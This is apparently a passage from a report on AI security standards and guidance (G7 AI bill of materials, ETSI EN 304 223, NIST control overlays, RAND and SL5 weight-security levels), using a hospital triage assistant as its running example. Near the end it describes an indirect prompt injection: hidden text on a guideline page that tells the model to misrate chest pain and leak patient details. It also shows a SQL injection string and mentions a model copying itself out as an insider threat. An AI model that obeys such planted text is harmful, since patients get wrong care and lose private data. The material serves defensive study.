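| Training method and settings | `modelCard.modelParameters` | `informationAboutTraining`, `hyperparameter` | Model training properties |
| Training datasets | Component of type `data` | `DatasetPackage`, linked by `trainedOn` | Dataset cluster |
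| Parent model | `pedigree.ancestors` | `descendantOf` link | Lineage, within the model description |

The G7 text has a weaker entry for the parent model than the two formats do. The working group mentions lineage, along with limitations, as one of several things to include in a general description of the model. A person can read such a description, but a program can't reliably follow it from one model to the next. The hospital would do better to use a separate element for dependencies, which can record that one component derives largely from another.

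The G7 elements are voluntary, and the working group expects to revise them. They add to the general elements for all software, which the US and its partners updated on 29 July in CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). This text replaced a 2021 baseline, and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* confirms that the 2026 elements apply to AI software.

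The G7 agencies wrote that an AI bill of materials is "not sufficient" by itself. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*, they advised connecting it to vulnerability scanners and security advisories. The formats also have gaps. Liu and Tsai examined CycloneDX and a draft format submitted to the IETF, and found that neither requires a quantised model's record to identify the calibration data used to quantise it.

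### What model pages leave out

Most information about models is in prose. A model card, usually shown on the model's page, describes the model's purpose, training, performance and limits. A datasheet does the same for a dataset. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (Appel, 2025) reviews research published since 2019 on machine learning documentation, machine learning security and ordinary software documentation.

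The review found that neither model cards nor datasheets have a section on security. The original model card design has nine sections and puts risks and harms under ethical considerations. Practitioners also leave much of the existing form blank. Appel cites a study by Liang and colleagues in which fewer than half the models had a card at all, and fewer than 20% of the cards had anything under risks and limitations. This may be partly because many practitioners know little about attacks on AI systems. In interviews that Appel also cites, 24% had not heard of any of the common types.

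Appel proposes adding a tenth section to model cards, on security. It would cover how attractive the model is to attackers, where its training data came from and whether anyone cleaned it, how the developer protected the model, any limits on queries, and the results of security tests. Datasheets would gain four questions, including whether any attacks on the dataset are known to have succeeded and whether it will receive security updates. The question about past attacks might be the most useful to the hospital, since the answer could rule out a dataset at once.

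The study did not test the additions. Appel suggests attacking systems documented with and without the new sections and comparing how often the attacks succeed. The results may be modest because developers who leave the present form half empty may do the same with a longer one, and those who fill it in may not know the answers. Published details of a model's defences could also help an attacker. The main benefit may be that the questions make developers think about attacks while they can still change the design.

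### Closing the traceability gap

In 2023, ENISA's review found that traceability was missing. Formats for it now exist, but warnings about a model still tend not to be carried over to models derived from it. Nguyen and colleagues found 419 models that other people had fine-tuned from 136 of the flagged models. One flagged model, a small text classifier, had 24 fine-tuned versions. Only four of these had switched to SafeTensors, and the host's scanners had not checked most of the rest.

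Stable identifiers would help a warning reach more users. The G7 text accepts several kinds. A name-based identifier, such as a package URL, is easy to search for, but the files behind the name can change. A content-based identifier, such as a SWHID, is computed from the files, so it always refers to the same content. However, every conversion or edit produces a new one. A record therefore needs both kinds, and so does a dataset. If the dataset is a list of web addresses, its content-based identifier has to cover the hashes of the images as well as the list.

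Vulnerability notices for models also need their own format or an extension of the present one. CVE numbers suit flaws in software, and Digregorio and colleagues obtained them for flaws in Keras, which its developers can fix with an update. A backdoor in a model's weights has no comparable patch, so the developer has to retrain or withdraw the model, and copies remain in use elsewhere. Protect AI's database attaches codes to models, but a code such as PYTCH-100 refers to a type of threat (code that runs when the model is loaded), so many unrelated models can share it.

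A usable notice would name the affected model, list the hashes of every affected release, and describe the flaw and how to recognise it. Software could then search bills of materials for the model and follow the parent links to every model derived from it. Each derived model would still need its own assessment, because the changes made to it may or may not have removed the flaw. Converting a model to SafeTensors removes hidden code but not a backdoor, and fine-tuning on clean data may only weaken the backdoor.

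None of this works unless people record fine-tuning when they do it. The record should include the parent model's identifier and hash, the hashes of the tuning datasets, the program and settings, the date, and the organisation responsible. The hospital can publish the hash of its patient dataset without publishing any patient records. Hugging Face already offers a `base_model` tag for the parent, but publishers fill it in themselves, and they named a parent for only 22.2% of the flagged models that Nguyen and colleagues studied. Some of the other models had no parent. Training software could write the entry automatically, because it already has to load the parent's files and can hash them then.

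## 2025: from the British code of practice to a European baseline standard

Training software can automatically record which model a new one was derived from, but somebody has to be responsible for keeping the record. On 31 January 2025, the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) set out responsibilities of this kind in a voluntary code. By December, ETSI had turned the code into a European Standard, EN 304 223, with few changes to its requirements.

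### From consultation to code

DSIT started from the guidelines that the NCSC and CISA had released in 2023, and invited comments on a draft code between May and August 2024. It received 123 responses. According to DSIT's *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025), 80% of those who answered the question supported its plan to publish a voluntary code and then use it as the basis for a global standard. Of the 11% who opposed the plan, some saw no need for a new standard, and others wanted the government to make security requirements mandatory at once.

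In response, DSIT added a thirteenth principle, on the end of a system's life. It renamed data controllers "data custodians", because "data controller" already has a meaning in data protection law. It also extended the definition of a developer to anyone who adapts a model, which covers a hospital that tunes a downloaded model.

Respondents disagreed about whether the draft gave enough detail to improve security: 45% said yes, 32% said no and 23% didn't know. DSIT called the 45% a majority, although it was less than half, and even among people who had said yes, the most common comment was a request for more detail. DSIT still kept the code general, explaining that "we did not want to make it prescriptive". It commissioned a separate guide from Sotiropoulos, a security architect at the IT company Kainos. *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* gives examples of how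 different organisations could meet each provision, and leaves them free to use other solutions.

DSIT's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is voluntary, so even its "shall" provisions apply only to organisations that have chosen to follow it.

### Two further versions

DSIT took the code to ETSI because industry has a large role there, ETSI's standards are free and its process is usually fast. ETSI (2025) published the text in April as a technical specification, TS 104 223. The provisions hardly changed, but ETSI extended the definition of a system operator to cover whoever maintains a system, and noted which of the specification's roles can correspond to roles in the EU's AI Act.

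ETSI's version also dropped a table of examples in which DSIT had said that organisations that offer or sell models, without developing or deploying them, were probably outside the code. That description seems to fit a model host, and ETSI's version leaves open whether a host has any duties.

More strangely, in the April version ETSI listed 21 outside documents as "necessary for the application" of the specification. They included a 2022 draft of NIST's risk framework and the final version that replaced it, a beta version of an OpenAI policy, and a software toolkit from Nvidia. Read literally, this meant the hospital needed all 21. In the December version, ETSI lists them only as useful background, "not required for conformance", so an assessor can work from a single 16-page document.

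The national standards bodies had to consult and vote on the specification between 8 September and 8 December 2025 before it could become a European Standard. In *Working towards a European baseline for secure AI*, Hall describes how DSIT and the British Standards Institution gathered views in the UK, including at an online session in November. According to ETSI's announcement, reprinted in Security World Market's *ETSI releases global EN standard for securing AI*, the vote gave the standard "a broader international scope". The vote also required the national bodies to adopt the standard.

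The vote left the provisions essentially unchanged, so approval did not make the requirements stricter. At least one apparent mistake also remained. All three versions define "affected entities" as people and technologies that are "not directly affected" by AI systems. The intended wording was probably "indirectly affected".

### Who has which duties

| Role | Definition | In the hospital example |
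|---|---|---|
| Developer | Creates or adapts a model or system | The base model's developer, and the hospital, because it tunes the model |
| System operator | Deploys or maintains the system | The hospital |
| Data custodian | Controls permissions for data and the data's integrity | All three hospitals, for their own patient records |
| End-user | Uses the system, as an employee or a consumer | Patients and reception staff |
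| Affected entity | Is "not directly affected" by the system | Perhaps a patient who never uses the assistant but waits longer because of its bookings |

One organisation can have several roles, and the hospital has three. Most duties fall on developers and system operators. Data custodians must ensure that a system's intended use suits the sensitivity of its data. End-users have a single duty, to protect sensitive data from unauthorised access, and affected entities have none.

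Naming the roles makes it harder for a supplier and a customer to each assume that the other has dealt with a risk. But ETSI addresses many provisions to "Developers and System Operators" together, without dividing the work between them. A hospital that bought a finished assistant would have to divide that work in its contract with the supplier. If it used a free model instead, it would have no contract with the developer, and ETSI accepts that some of the developers' provisions are "less applicable" to open-source models.

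### Thirteen principles in five phases

EN 304 223 contains 72 numbered provisions. Of these, 49 include at least one "shall", and the other 23 only make recommendations.

Secure design has four principles. The first, staff awareness, requires organisations to include AI in their security training and fit the training to each person's job. The second, designing for security, requires them to document the problem they want to solve and the security risks before deciding to build anything. It also requires them to investigate outside components and suppliers.

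The third principle is to evaluate threats and manage risks. Developers have to tell operators about threats they cannot resolve, and operators have to tell end-users. The hospital's end-users include any attacker who opens the assistant, so a detailed notice could help an attack. ETSI recommends the detail but does not require it, so the hospital can give a general warning.

The fourth principle, human responsibility, consists mostly of recommendations. But if the hospital counts a nurse's review of urgent cases as a protection, it "shall design, develop, verify and maintain technical measures" to make that review effective.

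Secure development covers the next five principles:

- Principle 5 is to identify, track and protect assets. It includes version control and recovery plans for attacks aimed at AI.
- Principle 6 is to secure the infrastructure. Organisations have to control access, publish a policy for reporting vulnerabilities, and test their plans for incidents.
- Principle 7 covers the supply chain. An operator that uses a poorly documented model has to justify the choice in writing, add protective measures and share the justification with end-users.
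- Principle 8 requires developers to document data, models and prompts.
- Principle 9 requires testing before release and before deployment. Organisations "should use independent security testers", so testing by their own staff is enough to meet the requirement.

Secure deployment has one principle, communication. Patients must be able to find out how the hospital will use and store their data and what the assistant's limitations are. Helping them during a security incident is recommended but not required.

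Secure maintenance has two principles. The eleventh requires developers to provide security updates where possible, but only recommends that they treat a major update as a new version and test it again. Under the twelfth, on monitoring, operators "shall log system and user actions" but only "should analyse their logs", so a hospital could meet the requirement by storing its logs without analysing them.

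The thirteenth principle, proper disposal of data and models, makes up the secure end-of-life phase.

The recommendations are concentrated in human oversight, testing and monitoring. Of the 15 provisions under these three principles, 11 contain no "shall". These activities are also the most likely to reveal an attack that the earlier measures missed.

### Four provisions at the hospital

ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025), adapted from the guide that DSIT commissioned, gives the example of a hospital whose chatbot uses another company's model over the internet to give general health advice and schedule appointments. The triage assistant runs on a model that the hospital tuned itself, so the hospital also needs the guide's advice for a company that trains a downloaded model to detect fraud. ETSI leaves verification methods out of the guide, but the provisions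 suggest what an assessor could ask to see.

Threat modelling comes first. Developers and operators "shall analyse threats", but covering attacks such as data poisoning is only a recommendation ("should"). The hospital could meet the requirement with an analysis that covers stolen passwords and leaves out the dishonest clerk. In its guide, ETSI recommends mapping how data flows through the system, recording the likelihood and severity of each threat, and analysing even the functions that the system doesn't use. For example, if the hospital's base model accepts images as well as text, staff should consider what an attacker could do by sending an image.

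An assessor could ask for the dated threat model, the data-flow diagram and the hospital's decision on each threat. A recent change may be the best test, because ETSI requires organisations to address the risks of any new or updated setting. Suppose the log shows that the assistant gained permission to cancel bookings in March. If the threat model dates from January and nobody has assessed the change since, the hospital has not met that requirement.

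The second provision calls for "a comprehensive inventory" of assets, including the connections between them. The hospital's inventory would contain the base model, the tuned weights, the three sets of patient records, the system prompt, the retrieval software and the account that makes bookings. The guide lists a machine-readable bill of materials as an optional addition for the company with the fraud detector.

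The assessor can pick entries from the list and find the assets, and can also pick running software and look for its entry. Connections are easier to forget, so the assessor could ask the appointment supplier which of the hospital's accounts have used its server this month and look for each one in the inventory. An old test account that still works but has no entry would show that the inventory is incomplete.

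The third provision, on sources, has different rules for different kinds of data. Developers "shall document" how they obtained public training data, where it came from and how they used it. The record "should" include at least the source, such as a web address, and the date and time. ETSI's reason is that people usually discover poisoned data after training, "if at all", and developers then need to find out whether they trained on it.

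The hospital's tuning data is not public, so this provision doesn't apply to it. A more general provision does apply, and it requires an audit trail for models, datasets and prompts. The medical guidelines that the assistant reads on the web are not training data. For those, the hospital has to use the guide, where ETSI suggests logging the address of each page and the time it was accessed.

An assessor could ask for the downloaded model's version, hash and download date, and for a written justification if the developer hasn't disclosed the training data. The hospital could show who sent each set of patient records, when it arrived and whether the signature was valid. The assessor could also ask when the assistant last read a specific web page that someone has reported as malicious.

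The recommended minimum record for public data does not include a hash of the content, so after a split-view attack it may not show what the developer downloaded.

Under the fourth provision, the hospital "shall involve Data Custodians and securely delete applicable data and configuration details" when it retires the assistant. Evidence could include a deletion record for every copy in the inventory, with the date, method and responsible custodian's approval. The assessor could then try to log in with the assistant's old account and ask staff to search the backups for the tuned weights. Backups need particular attention because ETSI also recommends being able to restore "a known good state", and each saved state is another copy to delete.

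The word "applicable" lets the hospital keep records that the law requires, but it also leaves the hospital to decide whether the weights count as data. ETSI names model weights only in the guide's fraud detector example.

A nearby provision requires an organisation that decides to "transfer or share ownership" of a model to "securely dispose of these assets". Read literally, this would require the hospital to delete the tuned model if it shared ownership with its two neighbours. In the guide, ETSI treats secure transfer and deletion as alternatives, which makes more sense.

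### Why the baseline is general

The standard has considerable practical advantages. It is free to download, so even a small supplier can be expected to have read it. It covers the whole life of a system, including retirement, which the draft code left out, and it gives a hospital a short list of roles to use in a contract.

Hall describes the standard's requirements as "clear, testable", which is true of some of them. An assessor can check in minutes whether the hospital has published a policy for reporting vulnerabilities. But developers must also put "proportionate protections" in place for confidential weights, and ETSI does not say how to judge what is proportionate. Operators choose their controls partly by cost and by their own tolerance for risk, so two hospitals facing the same threat could both comply, one with strong protection and the other with very little.

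The guide gives many examples but few numbers. In one example, ETSI recommends a limit of "X requests per minute per user" without giving a value for X. "Regularly" can mean anything from continuously to once a year, depending on the risk. One of the few figures is a month's notice before a model update, which would be too long for an urgent security fix. Because the guide is only a technical report, an assessor can't fail the hospital for ignoring it.

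DSIT and ETSI had reasons for this, since the provisions have to suit both a company that trains large models and a small organisation that adapts one. A request limit that protects the first might be useless to the second. *Shaping tomorrow*, DSIT's digital standards strategy for the UK for 2026 to 2030, adds that voluntary standards can adapt to new technology more easily than law can. Research on poisoning also supports some caution, because if ETSI had set a maximum percentage of poisoned data in April 2025, the limit would have looked wrong by October, when Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share.

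These are good reasons for leaving a universal figure out of a baseline, but weaker reasons against requiring each organisation to choose its own figure, write it down before testing and explain it. The hospital could then decide how many messages a patient may send per minute, and an assessor could check both the explanation and whether the limit works.

The generality also limits what compliance can prove. The standard states that "a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems" even after organisations have applied controls. This is more cautious than the January announcement of the standard by ETSI (2026), in which committee chair Scott Cadzow said that organisations could have "full confidence" in AI systems that are secure by design.

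### Adoption and testing in 2026

National bodies soon began to adopt the standard. Slovenia published ETSI's text as a national standard on 6 January 2026, after a public enquiry that ended in November.

The UK has been slower to update its own code. In DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025), the web page that introduces the code, the government promised to update the code and its guide to mirror ETSI's versions. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* (2026) reported in January that this would happen "soon", but in May the government's page still showed no update since the code's publication. The delay matters little in practice while the provisions are nearly identical, although a British supplier may have to ask which version a customer means.

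Publication by a national body doesn't show that anyone follows a standard. Hall expects organisations to refer to the standard in procurement and use it as evidence in audits. ETSI's guide advises chatbot owners to ask their suppliers for evidence of compliance. If large buyers such as hospitals did this, the voluntary standard could become a condition of sale.

Buyers would then need an agreed way to check suppliers' answers. WiredGov still listed the standard's companion specification on evaluation, TS 104 216, as in development in January 2026. Later that month ETSI (2026) announced a different specification, TS 104 008, for the automated and continuous assessment of AI systems that change through updates and retraining. It provides a general method for assessing quality, safety and transparency as well as security, but no set of tests for the 72 provisions.

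ETSI has meanwhile been adding detail in separate documents. It announced a report, TR 104 159, that would apply the principles to generative AI and be more prescriptive where necessary. In May it published *Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform* (2026), a technical specification for the platforms on which AI systems run. ETSI can therefore revise the details without putting the baseline through another national vote, but the hospital will have to track several documents to know what good practice is.

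## 2024 to 2026: American control catalogues and security levels

ETSI left most figures out of its baseline. NIST instead put blanks in many requirements of Special Publication (SP) 800-53, its catalogue of security and privacy controls, and each organisation has to fill them in. US federal agencies must use the catalogue, and other organisations may.

### Controls, baselines and overlays

A control is a numbered requirement. Related controls form families, such as access control (AC) and system and communications protection (SC). SC-7, for example, requires an organisation to monitor and control communications at the boundary of its system. A number in brackets marks an enhancement, which adds to a control. SC-7(10) requires the organisation to prevent exfiltration (the unauthorised transfer of information out of a system) and to test for it at an "organization-defined frequency". If a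 hospital sets that frequency to "every six months", an assessor can ask for the last two test reports. NIST follows each requirement with a discussion that explains the control and suggests techniques.

NIST sorts the controls into low, moderate and high baselines, according to how much harm a breach could do. An overlay adapts the catalogue to a particular kind of system. It can add controls that the baseline leaves out, adjust a requirement or fill in its blanks, and supplement a control's discussion with specific advice. An organisation that already uses SP 800-53 then only has to deal with the differences.

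NIST (2025) proposed a series of overlays for AI in an August 2025 concept paper. In January 2026, NIST (2026) issued an annotated outline of the overlay for organisations that use or fine-tune predictive AI, which produces forecasts or classifications rather than text or images. The outline's two example uses are predicting machine failures and screening job applicants.

NIST wrote entries for 11 controls, six of which are outside the moderate baseline. None changes a requirement. One fills in a blank by telling organisations to scan for vulnerabilities at intervals they choose, when they deploy the system, and after significant changes to the model or pipeline. The other additions are all to the discussions. NIST also listed 48 more controls it might include, among them SR-4, on provenance.

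### One control, adapted

SC-7(10) is one of the 11. Its original discussion is mostly about network traffic. It suggests watching for programs that call an attacker's server, comparing traffic with its usual volume, and looking for data hidden inside other data. These techniques are suited to catching a thief who copies a file of patient records and sends it outside the organization.

Suppose the hospital trained a second model on patient records to predict which patients will miss their appointments. Someone with a valid account could send the model many queries and use membership inference to find out whether a certain person had been a patient. No file would leave the hospital, and the queries would look like normal traffic from a busy clinic.

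In its addition covering this case, NIST calls for protection against the loss of training data, algorithms and data structures through ordinary use of the model, and warns that attackers can use what they learn to prepare better attacks. Tests should include looking for places where an attacker could introduce data that makes the model reveal more. How often to test may depend on how sensitive the data is and how critical the system is.

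The hospital's main asset is its patient records, so it is useful that the addition covers testing the model's answers as well as the network cable. But NIST does not specify which protections to use or how much leakage is too much, so an assessor could confirm that the hospital ran its tests on time but have no basis for failing it on the results.

NIST also assumes that the organisation has a working security programme and has already implemented the whole moderate baseline. That is reasonable for a federal agency, but a small supplier would have to build the baseline first, which is a much larger job than applying the overlay. NIST asked reviewers for alternatives and plans to revisit the assumption.

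### Five use cases, one outline

The overlay project has five use cases. NIST planned to cover them in four volumes, plus a general volume on method, IR 8605.

| Use case | Planned volume | Published by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Using and fine-tuning predictive AI | IR 8605A | Description in the concept paper; annotated outline |
| Adapting and using generative AI | IR 8605B | Description in the concept paper |
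| Security controls for AI developers | IR 8605C | Description in the concept paper |
| Using a single AI agent | IR 8605D | Description in the concept paper |
| Using several agents together | IR 8605D | Description in the concept paper |

The only available outline is for a different kind of system from the triage assistant, which is a generative model that the hospital tuned and that acts as an agent. Much of the advice would still apply. For instance, the entry on least privilege (AC-6) recommends giving each training pipeline and each running model its own identity, with access only to the data it needs. The hospital should likewise give its assistant a separate booking account.

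In January, NIST planned to release drafts of IR 8605 and IR 8605A by the third quarter of fiscal 2026, which ended in June, and to finish the series in 2027 if it had the resources. In early December, the project's web page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still had nothing newer than the January outline.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order that directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". On 20 October, NIST renamed its Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) project Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS).

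According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, the order defines SI as whatever US law already defines as AI, and it exempts existing rules, contracts and grants. The new name therefore does not mean that the overlays now concern machines more intelligent than people. The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress. NIST left its earlier publications unchanged, and Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reported in December that some agencies were still using "AI". Anyone searching for American guidance, or citing it in a contract, will need both names for a while.

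### Three related NIST documents

NIST develops the overlays by taking each attack in AI 100-2 E2025, the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, and looking for SP 800-53 controls that would prevent or limit it. Each entry in the outline lists the identifiers of the attacks it addresses, so a reader can see why a control was included. NIST issued the final taxonomy on 24 March 2025. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2025) listed no other publication under the project.

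SP 800-218A, published in July 2024, extends NIST's framework for secure software development to generative models and other large general-purpose models. Its practices for developers include checking training data for signs of poisoning before using it. NIST still names it as a source for the overlays and does not mark it as a draft.

The Cyber AI Profile, IR 8596, is broader and much less finished. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) released a preliminary draft, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, on 16 December 2025 and took comments until 30 January. It covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. NIST's *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025) organises the advice by the outcomes in the agency's Cybersecurity Framework, a general guide to managing security risk. An outcome is a result to aim for, and a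 control is a measure that helps produce it, so a hospital's managers might use the profile to set priorities and its engineers might use an overlay to act on them.

NIST planned to release a fuller public draft in 2026 and held three online working sessions on the profile in April and May. In November, NIST's page for the renamed project, *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments". So of the American documents written specifically for AI, the taxonomy and the development practices were complete at the end of 2026, but the overlays and the profile were not.

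### Theft of model weights

The overlays are meant for organisations that use AI in their ordinary business. The companies that train the most capable models have a different problem, because their weights are themselves valuable enough to steal. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, examines this threat.

RAND focused on weights because they contain the result of all the data, algorithms and computing power that went into training. The computing used to train GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million. A thief with the weights avoids that expense and can run the model for less than half a cent per thousand tokens, without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. Weights are also easier to guard than a model's design, which an engineer can memorize. A leading model's weights take up terabytes, and few people need to read all of them.

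For the same reason, RAND excluded models whose weights are already public. The hospital's base model is public, so nobody needs to steal it. The tuned weights are worth protecting, mainly because they contain traces of patient records.

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry, and listed 38 ways to steal model weights, from guessing passwords to a military takeover. With the experts' help, it rated from 1 to 5 how feasible each attack was for each of five groups of attackers. Each group has a matching security level (SL), and a system reaches that level if it can probably stop the group.

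| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of measures added |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor login; least privilege |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate-effort attacks | Weights only on servers; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software interfaces that make copying hard; two independent layers of security |
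| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage; hardware limits on the rate of output |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | The subject of a separate standard, drafted in 2026 |

A measure against an attack normally belongs in the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for that attack. Eight of the 38 attacks seemed feasible only for the two strongest groups of attackers, so a company that wants only SL3 can largely ignore those eight. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

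The scale gives companies and governments a common way to say which attackers a model should be safe from. It is less reliable as a test of security, because a company could adopt every measure for SL4 and still not know whether a foreign intelligence agency would get in. The experts agreed fairly well about weaker attackers but much less about states, whose best operations rarely become public, and RAND thinks its estimates may be too low. RAND also states that its lists are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

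SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest remaining risks at that level. To stop a dishonest employee from copying its tuned weights, the hospital would need some SL3 measures, such as giving fewer people access to them and having everyone else use an interface that returns predictions but never the weights.

### Why the highest level needs years of preparation

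RAND's five security levels left open much of what the top level, SL5, would require in practice. In March 2025 a group of engineers and security specialists founded the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort to work this out. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, by the group itself, lists decision-makers at AI companies, data centre operators and chip providers among the participants. The effort produced *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft dated March 2026 that appeared as a preprint in May.

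Thiergart and colleagues assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 people, skills years ahead of anything public, several years to work, up to $1 billion, and access that a state has built up over decades. The target is a company close to automating its own AI research. Such a company may earn more by using its best model for internal research than by serving customers with it, and a rival state would have strong reasons to steal or sabotage the model.

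The standard is an SP 800-53 overlay, partly because organisations with high security needs already use that catalogue. This first version covers only measures with long lead times. The aim is to let companies reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding they need it.

The six months are realistic only if much of the work is already done. A chip maker has to include security features in a processor before it sends the design for manufacture, and developing those features takes years. A company that asks for them after the chip is on sale has to wait for a later generation. Constructing a shielded building and recruiting and vetting its staff also take time. A finished chip or a building with windows is much harder to correct than software, which can often be patched after release, so security by design at this level involves procurement schedules as well as architecture.

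### What SL5 would require

The network that holds the most sensitive models has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. It contains "weight enclaves", isolated areas for the computers that need direct access to the weights. Each enclave must be in a single building and may run only software that the company has tested and signed. Researchers may not write and run code interactively inside the enclaves. AI-generated experiments run elsewhere on the closed network, in confined environments.

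Sites on the network can communicate over encrypted links. Each link must have at least two encryption devices in series, from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one supplier's device does not expose the traffic. Enclaves in different buildings must not connect directly, and larger transfers between them must go on encrypted physical media.

Thiergart and colleagues supplement SC-7(10) with a physical limit on how much data can leave an enclave per second. The limit should hold even if an intruder has control of the computers inside and nobody has noticed. If S is the size of the weights and R is the maximum rate, copying them takes at least

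T = S / R.

For a model of 2 terabytes and a limit of 10 kilobytes per second, T is 200 million seconds, or a little over six years. But an intruder who can run programs in the enclave might quantise the weights from 16 bits to 4 before sending them. This would cut the time to about 19 months, and the attacker described in the standard is patient enough to wait that long.

A lower limit would help, but the same connection carries the model's legitimate output. At about six bytes per word, 10 kilobytes a second is roughly 1,700 words a second. If each copy of the model wrote 50 words a second, the limit would allow only 33 copies. Thiergart and colleagues therefore suggest removing the model's intermediate reasoning before its answers leave the enclave, or sending out only high-level plans for weaker models to carry out. The method depends on the weights being much larger than the useful output.

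The hardware requirements centre on AI accelerators, the processors that train and run models. An accelerator must prove its identity, refuse unsigned code, encrypt its traffic with other accelerators and resist physical tampering. It must also protect its memory, even from the computer it is installed in. Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators fall short because they rely on a trusted execution environment in that computer's main processor, and Nvidia does not count physical attacks among the threats it protects against.

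The premises follow US rules for rooms where officials handle secret intelligence. Walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, windows are generally forbidden, and people enter through pairs of interlocking doors. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones have to stay outside. Electronic equipment gives off radio signals that an eavesdropper can interpret, so the building and the racks that hold the weights need shielding. The racks must weaken signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power.

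Every job gets one of five sensitivity levels. All staff complete a disclosure form modelled on the one for US government security clearances, and the company screens them again every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. People at the upper levels must report foreign contacts and give notice of travel, and those at the highest level also face restrictions after they leave the company. Only people at the upper levels may enter the protected area without an escort, and even they may not enter alone. Two people must approve any operation on the weights.

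### Costs and admitted gaps

Thiergart and colleagues give no price for any of this, so a company cannot yet weigh SL5 against other uses of the money. They are more open about the drawbacks for research. Developers now spread some training across several data centres, which constantly exchange updates. If those updates have to travel on physical media, such training may become impossible or need new methods. One speculative idea in the standard is to synchronise the sites once a day by carrying drives between them.

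They also admit that they do not know whether some of the measures would work:

- Private companies may be unable to vet staff well enough. They lack the government's sources, and privacy law in states such as California and Illinois may restrict monitoring.
- Nobody can reliably detect poisoned data or other hostile content from a sophisticated attacker. The standard requires companies to isolate and screen all incoming data anyway, and to pay for research into better detection.
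- Encrypted links over long distances may not withstand a capable state, even with two devices in series.
- Suitable accelerators may not be available in time.
- A company's own security chief would certify its premises, and Thiergart and colleagues question whether this gives real assurance.

The standard also classifies an AI model that tries to copy itself out of the company as an insider threat, but leaves measures specific to that threat to a later version.

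Closing several of these gaps depends on the government, which has better vetting powers and encryption devices that private companies cannot ordinarily buy. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who was lead author on RAND's 2024 report, proposes a national programme to develop the missing hardware, software, facilities and staff procedures.

Research ideas are even harder to contain. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applied RAND's approach to the techniques that make models better. An employee can pass on some of these in a short conversation, which a limit of 10 kilobytes per second would not prevent. The paper's main recommendation is to divide knowledge so that few people have all of it. At the top two levels, this could mean restricting remote work, travel and communication, which would make it harder for researchers to learn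 from each other.

### Ordinary organisations and the most capable states

NIST and the SL5 Task Force both adapted SC-7(10), and their versions have little in common beyond the original requirement.

| | NIST's outline for predictive AI | SL5 standard |
|---|---|---|
| Intended user | An organisation with the moderate baseline in place | An AI company close to automating its research |
| Loss to prevent | Facts about the data and model, leaked through answers | The complete weights |
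| Main addition | Tests for extraction through use | A hardware limit on outgoing data |
| Who chooses the figures | The organisation | The organisation |

Neither version could replace the other. A limit designed to hold back terabytes would not stop a patient's diagnosis from leaking out of the hospital, because a diagnosis takes up only a few bytes. Testing a model's answers does not stop an intruder who can copy the weights from the server.

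The hospital also could not adopt SL5's closed network, because its assistant has to read web pages, talk to patients and book appointments. AI companies have the same difficulty with any model they sell. RAND assumed in 2024 that leading models would be available online, but a model on the SL5 network cannot serve the public. SL5 is therefore an option for models that a company uses internally. For a commercial model, SL3 or SL4 is a more practical target, and a company that chooses either accepts that the most determined states could probably steal the model.

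The moderate baseline is a sensible place for the hospital to start. It can apply NIST's additions gradually to a system it already has, and most of them cost little more than staff time. However, managers may read the advice as more settled than it is. NIST's entry on system monitoring describes automated tools that identify attempts at poisoning and evasion, but Thiergart and colleagues, writing for companies with far larger security budgets, consider the best available defences insufficient against a sophisticated attacker. The hospital should therefore not rely on a monitoring tool to find the clerk's 200 false records.

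## 2023 to 2026: systems that read outside text and act through tools

An attacker can influence the triage assistant without poisoning patient records or stealing weights, by editing one of the web pages the assistant reads for medical guidelines. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) credits Greshake and colleagues with introducing this attack, called indirect prompt injection, in 2023. The attacker never contacts the assistant, and the patient using it is unaware of the attack.

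Suppose an attacker adds a paragraph to a guideline page on chest pain, in white text on a white background. It says that patients with chest pain have already been assessed, and instructs the model to rate them non-urgent, book the last free appointment of the month and give them a link with their name and symptoms in the address. If the model follows these instructions, the patient gets a false rating and a dangerously late appointment. If the patient also clicks the link, the attacker's website receives their name and symptoms.

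### Why the remedy for databases does not carry over

Databases had a similar problem for years. A booking program might ask for a surname and paste the answer into a command:

`SELECT * FROM bookings WHERE surname = 'Smith'`

Someone who types `x' OR '1'='1` instead of a surname changes the command to this:

`SELECT * FROM bookings WHERE surname = 'x' OR '1'='1'`

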